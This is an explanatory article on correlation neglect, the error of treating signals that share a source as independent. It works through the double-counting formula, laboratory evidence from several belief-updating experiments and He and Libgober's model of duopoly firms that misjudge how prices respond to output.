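# Correlation neglect in markets: how treating dependent signals as independent distorts inference and competition

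## What does it mean to neglect correlation and over-infer?

Correlation neglect is the mistake of treating pieces of information that share a source as if they came from separate sources. Suppose three newspapers all print a press agency's story that a company is about to lose a large contract. A reader who sees it in all three and assumes that each paper did its own reporting will be much more confident in the story than the evidence justifies.

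The mistake is easy to make because so much information comes from shared sources. Newspapers use the same agencies, and friends pass on what a common friend told them. In markets, the mistake can cost money. A trader who counts one rumour three times becomes too sure of what an asset is worth, and a firm that misjudges how much its information overlaps with a competitor's can misread the price its goods fetch. Economists call the general result over-inference, which means drawing too strong a conclusion from data, either by being too confident about an unknown fact or by overestimating some feature of the market.

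### State, signal and conditional correlation

The state is the unknown thing a person wants to learn, such as whether the company will lose the contract or how strong demand will be tomorrow. A signal is a noisy observation that carries information about the state. Bayesian updating is the correct rule for revising beliefs about the state after seeing a signal. It multiplies the prior odds of one possible state against another by how much likelier the signal is under the first than under the second.

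*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of how people learn from one another, contains the simplest version. The state is either High or Low, with equal chances, and each signal points to the true state with a probability above one half, say 0.7. After one signal for High, the odds are 7 to 3, so the reader should believe in High with probability 0.7. After three independent signals for High, the odds are (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, which is a probability of 0.93. The newspaper reader holds three copies of one signal, so she should stay at 0.7, but she treats the copies as independent and goes to 0.93.

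That calculation depends on the signals being independent *given the state*. Two good thermometers in the same garden will nearly always agree because both respond to the temperature, and this agreement is not a problem. But if both hang on the same sunny wall, then when one reads too high, the other does too. Conditional correlation is this tendency of the errors in two signals to move together once the true state is fixed. It is the only kind of correlation at issue in correlation neglect. *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019), which tests for the mistake in the laboratory, uses the word in the same way.

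### The double-counting formula

Most work on markets uses signals that are numbers. Let the state be $\omega$, and let a person receive $n$ signals $x_i = \omega + e_i$, where each error $e_i$ averages zero and has variance $s^2$. Let any two errors have correlation $\rho$, between 0 and 1. The natural summary of the signals is their average, and its error variance is a sum of $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances, divided by $n^2$:

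$$\frac{n s^2 + n(n-1)\rho s^2}{n^2} = \frac{s^2\,(1+(n-1)\rho)}{n}$$

Someone who neglects the correlation sets $\rho$ to zero and uses $s^2/n$ as the variance of the average. Precision is one over the variance, so they overstate the precision of the average by a factor of $1+(n-1)\rho$.

If four signals each have an error variance of 1 and their errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, their average has an error variance of 0.625. Someone who neglects the correlation thinks it is 0.25, which overstates the precision by a factor of 2.5. The four signals hold as much information as 1.6 independent ones.

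The effect on beliefs depends on what the person thought beforehand. Suppose the prior belief about the state and the signal errors are all normal (bell-shaped) with mean 0 and variance 1. Under Bayes' rule, the person should move from the prior mean toward the average signal by a fraction $1/(1+V)$, where $V$ is the error variance of the average. If the four signals average 1, the belief should move to 1/1.625, or about 0.62. Someone who neglects the correlation moves to 1/1.25, or 0.80.

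More signals make the gap worse. With the same correlation, variance and prior, it grows like this:

| Number of signals | True error variance of the average | Variance the neglecter uses | Correct belief after an average of 1 | Neglecter's belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
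| 100 | 0.505 | 0.01 | 0.66 | 0.99 |

The true variance of the average never falls below $\rho s^2$, here 0.5, because averaging cannot remove an error that all the signals share. A hundred signals are therefore barely better than ten, but someone who neglects the correlation expects the average to become exact as signals are added.

In the four-signal case, neglecting correlation makes a person's guesses only a little less accurate but makes the person far too confident in them. The neglecter's average squared error is 0.44, against a best possible 0.385 for someone who handles the correlation properly. But the neglecter believes the error is 0.20, less than half the actual figure. This is a serious problem for anyone who decides how much to bet based on how accurate they think their guesses are.

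The neglecter's beliefs also swing too far each time, though they are right on average because the signals err upward as often as downward. In the example, the neglecter's belief has a variance of 1.04 across repetitions, which is more than the variance of the state itself. A correct Bayesian's belief can never vary more than the state.

In these examples every signal is equally correlated with every other, so the neglecter weights the signals correctly against one another and errs only in how much to trust them as a group. In practice, some signals are usually repeated more than others. Suppose a person has two equally good and independent sources, A and B, and hears A's view from two acquaintances and B's from one. Leaving prior beliefs aside, the right estimate is the average of the two views, but a neglecter who counts three independent voices gives A two thirds of the weight. If A's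 view is 3 and B's is 0, the neglecter estimates 2 instead of 1.5 and is also too confident in that estimate.

### Where the idea came from

*On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973) contains an early example of correlation neglect. Kahneman and Tversky asked people to predict students' grade averages from pairs of aptitude tests. They said that the tests in one pair were highly correlated, that those in the other were uncorrelated, and that all four predicted college performance equally well. Under these conditions the uncorrelated pair predicts grades better, because its second test adds information the first lacks. (If each test has a correlation of 0.4 with grades, two uncorrelated tests together explain 32% of the variation in grades, while two tests with a correlation of 0.6 between them explain 20%.) Yet the subjects were more confident when they predicted from the correlated pair,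 over the whole range of predicted grades. Kahneman and Tversky named the wider habit of feeling very confident in highly fallible judgments the "illusion of validity".

Kahneman and Tversky argued that people take consistency as a sign of reliability. People feel safer predicting a B average from two Bs than from an A and a C, and correlated tests tend to give matching scores. This mistake is somewhat different from the one in the formula. Someone who merely set $\rho$ to zero would be equally confident about both pairs of tests, but Kahneman and Tversky's subjects were *more* confident about the correlated pair, which predicts less accurately.

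Someone who does not know how noisy the signals are might judge it from how closely they agree. But shared errors do not show up as disagreement, so four signals with a true error variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 will scatter around their own average as if the variance were 0.5. A neglecter who relies on that scatter gives the average a variance of 0.125 and moves to a belief of 0.89, whereas one who knew the true variance of each signal would move only to 0.80.

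DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, modelled people who talk to one another and fail to allow for possible repetition in what they hear, a failing they called persuasion bias. In their model, a person's influence on the group's opinion depends on how well connected that person is as well as on how accurate. As in the A-and-B example above, but across a whole network, a well-connected person's view comes back to everyone by several routes, and everyone counts it each time.

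### Two errors with one name

So far the signals have all belonged to one person. Economists also use "correlation neglect" for a mistake about how one's own signal relates to someone else's, and this mistake has quite different consequences.

Correlation neglect comes up when two firms sell the same product and each has private information about demand. *Evolutionarily Stable (Mis)specifications* (He and Libgober, 2020) models this situation, with each firm seeing a single signal of the day's demand and then deciding how much to produce. With only one signal, a firm has nothing to double-count. The noise in that signal doesn't depend on what the rival has seen, so even a firm that is badly wrong about the correlation between the two signals estimates demand correctly, but its beliefs about the rival are wrong.

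In the earlier example, demand has mean 0 and variance 1, and the error in each firm's signal has variance 1. A firm that sees a signal of 1 should estimate demand at 0.5, whatever the correlation $\rho$ between the two firms' errors. But its best forecast of the *rival's* signal does depend on $\rho$. That forecast is the covariance of the two signals divided by the variance of one, which here is $(1+\rho)/2$. If the true correlation is 0.5, the firm should expect the rival to have seen 0.75. A firm that believes the errors are independent expects 0.5.

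The mistake also distorts the neglecting firm's belief about the rival's estimate of demand. The rival also halves its signal to estimate demand, so the neglecting firm expects that estimate to be 0.25, when it should expect 0.375. Economists call a belief about someone else's belief a higher-order belief, and *Higher-Order Beliefs and (Mis)learning from Prices* (He and Libgober, 2025) is a later paper on the same competition. A firm that is wrong about the rival's signal will be wrong about the rival's output, so it will misread the market price, which depends on both firms' output.

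People who neglect correlation among their own signals become too sure about the state. If they instead neglect correlation between their own signal and a rival's, their belief about the rival is distorted but their belief about the state is not. Results about one error do not carry over to the other, so it helps to check which one a paper with "correlation neglect" in its title studies.

A third use of the phrase concerns investors who ignore the correlation between asset *returns*. Suppose someone puts half their money in each of two shares, whose returns each have a variance of 1 and have a correlation of 0.5. The portfolio's variance is 0.75, but an investor who ignores the correlation thinks it is 0.5. The arithmetic is the same as in the double-counting formula with two signals, which is perhaps why the literatures are mixed together. *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, a paper on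 the power of the news media, cites both Kallir and Sonsino's *The Neglect of Correlation in Allocation Decisions* (2009) and work on persuasion bias. But the investor's mistake is about how payoffs move together, and someone can make it even after learning everything about each share separately. It causes too little diversification, or the wrong kind. It doesn't affect whether the investor reads evidence correctly, which is the subject here.

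### Projection bias

A firm can also overestimate how closely its rival's signal resembles its own, which He and Libgober call projection bias. They describe the link between the two firms' signals with a parameter $\kappa$ (kappa), which runs from 0, where the errors are independent, to 1, where the two firms always see the same thing. A firm suffers from correlation neglect if it perceives a $\kappa$ below the true value, $\kappa^*$, and from projection bias if it perceives one above it. Kappa is a mixing weight and does not equal the correlation coefficient. At a $\kappa$ of 0.3, for example, the errors have a correlation of about 0.16. In the numerical example, a firm that took the correlation to be 0.8 when it was 0.5 would expect the rival to have seen a signal of 0.9, but like the neglecting firm, it would still estimate demand at 0.5.

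In behavioural economics, "projection" can also mean exaggerating how far one's future tastes will resemble one's current ones, as in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2003). The standard example is a hungry shopper who buys too much food for next week. This bias need not involve other people or signals. The paper's formal model covers, for example, people who form habits, consume too much early in life and then save less than they had planned.

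Two related ideas do involve other people. *Information Projection* (Madarász, 2012) models people who overestimate how much others share their information, such as a supervisor who judges past decisions using facts learned later. *Quality is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Gagnon-Bartsch and Rosato, 2023) studies consumers who overestimate how much others share their tastes, and so draw the wrong conclusion about a product's quality from what others buy and pay. He and Libgober's version is closest to Madarász's, but their firm correctly believes that its rival has its own signal and is wrong only about how similar the two signals are.

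### Price sensitivity and aggression

Two more terms describe what firms learn and what they do. The first is price sensitivity, written $r$: how much the market price falls when average output rises. In He and Libgober's model the price is

$$P = \omega - r\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}(q_1+q_2) + \text{noise}$$

where $\omega$ is the state of demand and $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the two firms' outputs. If $r$ is 2, an increase of one unit in average output lowers the price by 2. A firm that starts out unsure of $r$ has to work it out from the prices it sees, and in this model a firm that neglects the correlation between its own signal and its rival's ends up with an estimate that is too high. That is the other form of over-inference: the firm has an accurate view of demand and an exaggerated view of how hard output pushes down the price.

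He and Libgober call $r$ the price elasticity, which can mislead, because a high $r$ means a low elasticity of demand in the textbook sense. Textbooks define that elasticity as the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by one percent. If the price and the average output are both 10 and $r$ is 0.5, a one percent price rise reduces the quantity buyers want by 2%, so demand is elastic. If $r$ is 2 instead, the same price rise reduces it by only half a percent, so demand is inelastic. Buyers who barely react to price will take extra output only at a much lower price, so each additional unit lowers the price a lot. When He and Libgober write that a biased firm believes elasticity to be lower than it is, they mean that the firm thinks it can sell more without lowering the price much.

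Aggression is how strongly a firm's output responds to its private signal. He and Libgober look at strategies in which output is a fixed multiple of the signal, $q = \alpha x$, where $\alpha$ is the firm's aggression. A signal of 2 leads to an output of 0.8 if $\alpha$ is 0.4 and 1.2 if $\alpha$ is 0.6. For a trader, the equivalent is the position size per unit of signal.

A more aggressive firm responds more strongly to its signal, raising output more when it thinks demand is strong and cutting it more when it thinks demand is weak. Signals in the model measure demand relative to its average, so they are negative about as often as positive, and average output over many days is the same whatever the value of $\alpha$. (The model allows negative output, which He and Libgober interpret as offers to take unwanted goods off the market for a fee.) But the firm's extra output comes when its rival,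 if the rival's signal is at all similar, also wants to produce more.

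## Do people treat correlated signals as independent in experiments?

Many people do, at least when it takes some thought to see that the signals share a source. The main evidence comes from experiments by Enke and Zimmermann with more than 1,000 subjects, most of them students at the University of Bonn.

### Four computers and three intermediaries

Subjects had to estimate how many items an imaginary container held. Four computers, A to D, each drew a signal that was right on average, with errors independent of the others'. In the uncorrelated treatment, subjects saw A's signal directly, and three computer intermediaries passed on the signals of B, C and D unchanged. In the correlated treatment, each intermediary instead reported the average of A's signal and the signal of B, C or D, much as different newspapers draw on the same press agency.

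Both groups could work out the same four signals, so any difference between their answers must come from how they handled that information. Enke and Zimmermann also made sure that the subjects knew how the numbers were produced. Before starting, subjects had to answer control questions correctly, including some that required them to calculate what the intermediaries would report.

In the first task on Enke and Zimmermann's list, the four signals were 12, 9, 10 and 0, and the best estimate is their average, 7.75. The uncorrelated group saw these numbers and only had to average them. The correlated group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6, where each of the last three was an intermediary's average of 12 and one other signal. To recover 9, 10 and 0, they had to double each intermediary's number and subtract 12. A subject who simply averages the four messages gets 9.88. This gives A's signal, 12, a weight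 of five eighths and each of the others one eighth, when all four should get a quarter. Across many tasks, averaging the messages produces an error variance 75% larger than averaging the signals.

The median answer was 8 in the uncorrelated group and 9.1 in the correlated group. The two groups' answers differed significantly in nine of ten such tasks, each time in the direction of double-counting A. The gap was sometimes large. When the true number was 46,422, the correct average of the signals was 38,910.5, and the average of the correlated messages was 25,625. The median answer was 38,885.5 in the uncorrelated group and 30,277 in the correlated group.

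Enke and Zimmermann measure the size of the mistake with a number they call $\chi$ (chi). If $b$ is the subject's answer, $\bar s$ the average of all four signals, $s_A$ A's signal and $\bar s_{BCD}$ the average of the other three, then

$$b = \bar s + \tfrac{3}{8}\,\chi\,(s_A - \bar s_{BCD})$$

The 3/8 is the extra weight that A gets from full double-counting (5/8 − 1/4). A $\chi$ of 0 gives the correct answer, and a $\chi$ of 1 gives the plain average of the messages. In the first task, A's signal exceeds the average of the other signals by 5.67, so an answer of 9.1 implies a $\chi$ of about 0.64.

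Each subject's score is the median of their ten values of $\chi$. The median score was 0.68 in the correlated treatment and 0.05 in the uncorrelated one. Tripling the money at stake made subjects spend longer on the tasks but hardly changed the median scores, which were 0.65 and 0.02.

Correlation neglect cost subjects money. Enke and Zimmermann paid each subject for one randomly chosen task. The payment was €10 minus a penalty that grew with the square of the percentage error, so an answer more than 25% off earned nothing. The correlated group earned about €2.70 less than the uncorrelated group, almost half of subjects' average earnings beyond their fixed fee. With triple stakes the difference was €5.40, although the statistical evidence for it is weaker (p = 0.09).

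Scores in the correlated treatment bunch around 0 and 1, so the median of 0.68 does not mean that a typical person makes about two thirds of the mistake. Some subjects worked back to the original signals, and others averaged what they saw. Enke and Zimmermann fitted a statistical model that sorts the 94 subjects in the two correlated treatments into two types, with 17% in a group with a $\chi$ near 0.06 and 83% in a group with a $\chi$ of about 0.79. The larger group's answers are very scattered, so it probably includes people who were confused, and the 83% is best read as an upper limit on the share of real double-counters. Subjects with better school grades and higher scores on a reasoning test double-counted less.

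The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. When Enke and Zimmermann gave subjects a prior belief and changed several other details, the median was 0.39 in the correlated treatment and 0.00 in the uncorrelated one. When subjects could read the instructions at their own pace, the correlated median was 0.24. In a more realistic version, subjects read newspaper reports of economic growth forecasts, one of which partly repeated another because the same German institute had contributed to both. Their estimates also showed signs of double-counting.

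Enke and Zimmermann asked subjects for a single best estimate but never asked how sure they were of it. Their results therefore show that people give a repeated source too much weight, but they are not direct evidence of the other effect of neglect, which is that people become too confident.

### Noticing the problem, or doing the sums?

Enke and Zimmermann divide the task into three steps. A subject has to notice that A's signal appears in every message, understand that they need to recover the original signals, and do the arithmetic. Enke and Zimmermann varied the experiment to find out at which step people go wrong.

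They started by shrinking the problem to two computers and one intermediary, so that subjects saw A's signal and the average of A and B. The median $\chi$ fell to 0.00, so the typical subject no longer made the mistake. But in this version the intermediary's message is the right answer and subjects only have to copy it, so we can't tell which of the steps had become easier.

The next version kept the two computers but had three intermediaries. Subjects saw A's signal twice, the average of A and B, and a mixture of three quarters A and one quarter B. They could still answer correctly by copying the average, so the arithmetic was no harder, but they had more numbers to look at. The median $\chi$ rose to 0.25, and the mean was about a third of a point higher than in the two-message version.

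Other versions kept the original four computers and drew attention to the correlation in different ways:

| Version of the correlated treatment | What changed | Median $\chi$ |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | 0.68 |
| Two computers, one intermediary | Fewer signals and messages | 0.00 |
| Two computers, three intermediaries | More messages, same arithmetic | 0.25 |
| Alternating | Five correlated and five uncorrelated tasks for the same person | 0.02 |
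| Hint about the intermediaries | "Think carefully about what the intermediaries do!" | 0.09 |
| Hint about the remedy | Advice to work out the average of the computers' signals | 0.00 |

The hint about the intermediaries is the most informative of these. It removed most of the mistake without giving subjects a method or helping with the sums, so they were evidently able to do the arithmetic and willing to do it once they saw the reason. Enke and Zimmermann do not try to separate noticing the problem from knowing the remedy, but this result suggests that noticing is the larger obstacle. The alternating version is harder to interpret because its control questions made subjects calculate messages under both systems, which may have taught them something as well as drawing their attention to the problem.

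People correct a distortion when it affects each number separately, so taking numbers at face value doesn't seem to explain why they double-count. To test this explanation, Enke and Zimmermann had the intermediaries multiply independent signals by 1.5 before passing them on, and subjects corrected for this almost perfectly. In a further version, machines added a known constant to each of the correlated averages. Subjects subtracted the constant but still double-counted A's signal. People have more trouble with a distortion that exists only in the relation between several numbers.

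The evidence fits better with people misunderstanding where their information comes from than with people struggling with the arithmetic. If so, a reminder works, but only for the setting it describes. The distinction matters for how economists model correlation neglect, because if arithmetic were the problem, it would make sense to treat neglect as a way of saving effort, and higher stakes should reduce it.

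### When the correlation is weak

In Enke and Zimmermann's task, every message draws on the same source. Hossain and Okui (2019), in *Belief Formation Under Signal Correlation*, varied how strongly the signals were correlated and found that people do not always give correlated signals too much weight.

In one experiment, 172 subjects in Amsterdam and Toronto predicted the earnings per share of fictitious companies over 50 rounds. In each round, they saw ten analysts' forecasts, some from group A and some from group B, along with the average for each group. In most treatments, the errors in group A's forecasts were independent, with a variance of 500. Each error in group B's forecasts combined a part shared by the whole group with a part specific to that forecast. Subjects knew all the variances, so they only had to decide how much weight to give each average.

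The table covers rounds with three forecasts from group A and seven from group B. The "full neglecter" knows how noisy each forecast is but treats all the errors as independent.

| Treatment | Correlation of errors within group B | Best weight on B's average | Full neglecter's weight | Subjects' weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| Moderate | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
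| Weak | 0.06 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Zero | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.69 |

(In the moderate treatment group B's errors have a variance of 500. In the others it is 265.)

Subjects relied too much on group B when its correlation was strong or moderate, as correlation neglect predicts. But they relied on it too little when its correlation was weak or absent, which neglect alone cannot produce.

Hossain and Okui explain this with a second mistake, in how subjects judged the noise in the signals. Subjects behaved roughly as if they mistook standard deviations for variances. Group B's forecasts, with a variance of 265, are nearly twice as precise as group A's, with a variance of 500. But the standard deviations are about 16 and 22, which makes the groups look much more alike, so subjects gave the worse forecasts too much weight. When the correlation is weak, this mistake has a larger effect than correlation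 neglect. In the model that fits best, subjects treat about 85% of the shared noise as independent, and Hossain and Okui cannot rule out that they treat all of it that way.

Part of the data fits a simpler explanation, that subjects just average all ten forecasts, which would give group B a weight of 0.70 in every row. With this mix of forecasts, Hossain and Okui can reject that rule in the strong and moderate treatments, but not in the weak and zero ones. Subjects did notice the correlation to some extent, since their weight on group B fell from 0.69 to 0.50 as its correlation rose. But they adjusted far too little, as the best weight fell from 0.81 to 0.40.

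*Belief formation under signal correlation* (Hossain and Okui, 2024), the published version of the paper, adds experiments that support the same pattern. It also reports large differences between people, with most making both mistakes.

### Good news and redundant news

So far, correlation neglect has looked like a failure of attention or understanding, but it might also be convenient. Someone who hears the same compliment from two friends may prefer not to ask whether one got it from the other.

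In *Motivated Mislearning*, Bolte and Fan (2022) tested this online with American participants. Participants took a short intelligence test but weren't told whether they had scored in the top half. Two computer players, Ann and Bob, then each reported "top" or "bottom", and each report had a two-thirds chance of being correct. Bob had a 50% chance of repeating Ann's report and otherwise gave a new one. When the two reports agreed, participants judged how likely it was that Bob's was new.

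When two reports agree, a person should suspect that the second repeats the first, because a fresh report would sometimes disagree. Someone who initially sees an even chance of being in the top half should then think there is a 36% chance that the second report is fresh. For any starting belief, this probability should lie between 25% and 40%. Participants' answers were well above these values. Those who had scored in the bottom half and heard good news twice answered 49% on average.

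Bolte and Fan compared participants for whom the right answer was the same. Among the 444 whose reports agreed, those who got good news put the probability about 4 percentage points higher than those who got bad news (p = 0.036). The difference vanished in a control group, where the state was a random draw unrelated to the test. People seem a little readier to treat repeated news as new evidence when it flatters them. The effect is small, however, and it didn't appear when participants only had to guess whether Bob's report was new.

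It also had no detectable effect on people's final beliefs about their scores. Good and bad news moved those beliefs about equally, and only about 60% as far as Bayes' rule requires. With even prior odds, two matching "top" reports should raise the probability of being in the top half to 71%. Although participants underestimated the repetition, Bolte and Fan's estimates imply that they went to only about 64%, slightly less than one report alone would justify.

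### Learning from other people

Correlated signals often come from watching others, because people who act later have seen what people did earlier. Economists usually call treating these signals as independent "redundancy neglect". This error still concerns a person's own evidence, since each action they observe is a signal to them.

Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2018), in *An Experiment on Social Mislearning*, gave each participant a number and asked for the sum of that number and all earlier participants' numbers. In one treatment, participants moved one at a time and saw every earlier entry. The right method is to add one's own number to the latest entry, which already includes all the earlier numbers. If everyone's number is 1, the first four entries should be 1, 2, 3 and 4. A fourth participant who instead adds their own number to all three earlier entries would enter 7. About 75% of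 participants used the right method, and the double-counting by the other 25% did only mild damage.

In another treatment four people moved at the same time, which made the problem much harder. Suppose again that every number is 1. The first four people enter 1 each. The next four see a total of 4, add their own number and enter 5 each. Someone in the third group sees four 1s and four 5s. The right answer is 9, because nine people have had a number so far, but each of the four 5s includes the first group's total. To get 9, the participant must add up the 5s, subtract three times the first group's total and add their own 1. Adding up all the entries and their own 1 gives 25. Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker call the subtraction anti-imitation, and participants did it in only 35% of the cases where the need for it was clearest.

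This fits what Enke and Zimmermann found. People manage when the right answer is directly visible, such as the latest entry or a single intermediary's message, and fail when they have to correct for overlap between signals.

Not all experimental evidence supports correlation neglect. In *Information Redundancy Neglect versus Overconfidence* (Angrisani, Guarino and colleagues, 2021), subjects took turns stating what they thought a good was worth, after seeing a private signal and everyone's earlier statements. The results contradicted a model of redundancy neglect and matched one in which people are overconfident. The conflict with other experiments may be smaller than it looks, because Eyster and colleagues also found that most people handled redundant information correctly when they moved one at a time.

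Dasaratha and He (2019), in *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning*, varied how many earlier guesses each subject could see, rather than trying to infer the mistake from each person's answers. Seeing more guesses should not hurt a rational learner, but someone who treats every guess as independent will double-count more often in a denser network, where there are more links between people. Subjects gained twice as much accuracy from seeing others' guesses in sparse networks as in dense ones, which is hard to explain if people handle repetition correctly.

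Outside the laboratory the evidence is mixed. In a field experiment by Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri, which Dasaratha and He describe, people who talked repeatedly with the same neighbours failed to allow for the repetition. But in *Treasure Hunt*, a field experiment in which information spread through conversations, the data best fitted the assumption that people track the source of each piece of news and so avoid counting it twice. News travelled at most two steps in that network, which makes its source easier to remember.

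People also often give too little weight to what others do, an error that works in the opposite direction from correlation neglect. In *Errors in Learning from Others' Choices* (Foroughifar, 2021), subjects guessed which of two boxes a ball came from. Sometimes they saw the ball themselves, and sometimes they saw only the guess of another participant who had seen it, which should be just as informative. They made more use of the ball than of the guess. The gap narrowed when a computer with a known rule replaced the other participant, and it disappeared when subjects saw both the guess and the ball behind it.

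Çelen, Geng and Li (2020) found in *Belief Error and Non-Bayesian Social Learning* that people would pay less to see others' guesses than to see equivalent evidence for themselves. Hossain and Okui showed their subjects the average of everyone's predictions. The best response was to adopt that average, but subjects kept a weight of about 19% to 26% on their own earlier prediction.

A person can therefore trust each individual too little and still count the same individual's information more than once. With little repetition, they will probably follow the crowd too little, but in a dense network, double-counting can make them follow it too much.

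### School places and share portfolios

Correlation also matters when people choose among risks. Suppose a student applies to three schools that each accept half of their applicants. If the schools decide independently, the chance of three rejections is one in eight. If all three rank applicants by the same exam, a student rejected by one will be rejected by all, and the chance is one in two. In school-choice experiments, Rees-Jones, Shorrer and Tergiman found that subjects submitted riskier lists of applications and left out attractive safe options when schools used a common ranking. They attribute at least part of this to correlation neglect. The mistake is about which outcomes will happen together, so a student may make it even after correctly judging the chance of admission at each school.

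Experiments also find that people neglect the correlation between asset returns when they invest. In a portfolio experiment by Eyster and Weizsäcker, subjects treated correlated assets as uncorrelated and tended to divide their money equally. Ungeheuer and Weber found that investors respond to how often two shares move together, but not to the correlation itself. They spread their money more when joint movements were less frequent, even if rare extreme ones made the correlation higher. Portfolio choices also depend on willingness to take risk, so they are a poor guide to what people believe.

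### Do people generally over-infer?

Outside the special case of correlated signals, laboratory experiments usually find that people draw conclusions that are too weak, not too strong. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, argue that the direction of the error depends on how informative the signal is, and that earlier experiments had mostly used strong signals.

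In one experiment, 500 people saw a signal about which of two equally likely states was true. The probability $p$ that the signal was right, which is also the correct belief after one signal, took 16 values. People's answers were too low when $p$ was above about two thirds and too high when it was below 0.6, with the switch at about 0.64. They treated the weakest signals as about twice as strong as they were.

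Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler summarise the pattern with a formula. Let $S$ be the logarithm of the odds that a signal justifies, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. People behave on average as if the strength were

$$\hat S = 0.88 \times S^{0.76}$$

On average, people move to a belief of about 0.52 after a signal that justifies 0.51, but only to about 0.83 after one that justifies 0.90. The proposed explanation is that people perceive a signal's strength imprecisely and so shift their estimate of it toward a middle value. This resembles the second mistake in Hossain and Okui's experiment, where participants treated precise and imprecise forecasts too similarly.

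They also found, as several earlier studies had, that people respond too little to the number of signals. This counteracts double-counting. Someone who takes four copies of a report for four separate reports overestimates how much evidence they have, but they may not become much too sure if they also respond weakly to the number of reports. Bolte and Fan's participants, for example, ended up too cautious. The double-counting formula assumes that a person's only mistake is setting the correlation to zero, but real people make several mistakes at once. The formula therefore estimates the overconfidence that neglect would cause by itself, which can be higher than people's actual overconfidence.

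The pattern also appears where the stakes are higher. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler inferred the market's beliefs over time from prices on a sports-betting exchange and prices of options on the S&P 500 share index. These beliefs moved more than the news justified long before an event, when a day's news usually reveals little about the result, and too little close to the event, when news is informative.

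Bastianello and Imas (2026), in *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, argue that people who overlook one feature of a problem overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones, while people who overlook several can overreact to both. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (2026), participants underreacted to signals when inferring the underlying state but overreacted to the same signals when forecasting a future outcome. This difference matters for markets because traders and firms usually need forecasts, such as tomorrow's price, while participants in most experiments on correlation neglect are asked to infer a state.

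### Would experience and feedback remove the mistake?

Enke and Zimmermann's subjects never learned the true number between tasks, so they had little chance to improve. Feedback might not have helped much anyway, because in four of the ten tasks the double-counter's answer was closer to the truth than the correct estimate. In the first task, for example, the true number was 10, the correct estimate was 7.75 and the double-counter's was 9.88. Double-counting loses money on average, but someone who looks back over a few results will often find that it seemed to work.

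When subjects got feedback, it had little effect. Hossain and Okui told subjects the true earnings after each of the 50 rounds and saw no sign that they moved toward the best weights. Enke and Zimmermann had people trade assets using the same messages and revealed the true value after each round, and there was also little learning. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler did find that people who had done more rounds made smaller mistakes, with both weak and strong signals, but their task involved one signal at a time, so there was no correlation to overlook.

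These sessions lasted a few hours at most. A firm that has sold the same product for ten years has thousands of days of sales to learn from, and it can pay someone to ask where its information comes from. Since a one-line hint removed most of the mistake in Bonn, an adviser might do the same for a company. Firms that keep misreading their market may also go out of business, an effect these experiments don't include. Professional experience alone probably doesn't eliminate errors in learning from others. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a field experiment at the Chicago Board of Trade in which financial professionals followed other people's wrong actions over their own signals. That could be double-counting, but a perfectly rational person will also sometimes follow a crowd into a mistake.

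In other ways, a firm's position is harder than a subject's. The experimenters told subjects exactly how their signals were related, whereas a firm has to work this out or assume it. Subjects who got feedback also saw the true state, such as the company's actual earnings. A firm usually sees only its price and its sales, and a lower price than expected could be due to demand, its rival's output or chance.

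None of these experiments tests how people judge how closely a rival's signal resembles their own, as firms must in He and Libgober's model. The closest are those in which subjects had to interpret or pay for another person's guess, but these concern whether the other person responds sensibly to what they saw, not whether the two people's errors are linked. The subjects also had nothing like price sensitivity to estimate, so a wrong belief about correlation could not lead them to a wrong belief about how the market works.

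## Why would a firm that neglects correlation misjudge how prices respond to output?

A firm that neglects correlation misjudges how much its rival is producing. When its own signal is good, it underestimates how likely the rival's signal is to be good too, so it expects the rival to produce less than it does. The price then turns out lower than the firm expected, and it concludes that extra output lowers the price more than it really does. This explanation comes from He and Libgober's model of two competing firms, in which the firm's own sales records never contradict its mistaken belief.

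### The duopoly

The state of demand $\omega$ changes daily and follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\sigma_\omega^2$. Before producing, firm $i$ sees a signal $s_i = \omega + \varepsilon_i$, whose error is

$$\varepsilon_i = \frac{\kappa z + (1-\kappa)\eta_i}{\sqrt{\kappa^2+(1-\kappa)^2}}$$

Here $z$ is an error that both firms share, such as a mistake in a market report they both buy, and $\eta_i$ is firm $i$'s own, such as a mistake by its sales staff. Both have variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. The denominator keeps the error's total variance at $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ whatever $\kappa$ is. The correlation between the two firms' errors is then

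$$c(\kappa) = \frac{\kappa^2}{\kappa^2+(1-\kappa)^2}$$

which is one half when $\kappa$ is one half.

The firms choose their outputs at the same time, and the price is again $P = \omega - r\cdot\frac12(q_1+q_2) + \zeta$, where $\zeta$ is noise. Firm $i$ earns $q_iP - \frac12 q_i^2$, where the second term is the cost of production, which quadruples when output doubles.

In Cournot competition, firms choose how much to produce. The base model, in which firms have private information, goes back to Vives's *Aggregation of Information in Large Cournot Markets* (1988). Bergemann and Morris, in *Robust Predictions in Games with Incomplete Information* (2013), used the same family of games to study how outcomes change with what the players know. He and Libgober also allow a firm to be wrong about how its information relates to its rival's while it learns about the market.

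Each firm in the model knows everything except the price sensitivity $r$, the variance of the price noise and the true correlation parameter $\kappa^*$. It estimates $r$ and the noise variance from experience, but no evidence can change its belief about $\kappa$. If that belief is wrong, the firm's model is misspecified, meaning that it rules out the truth.

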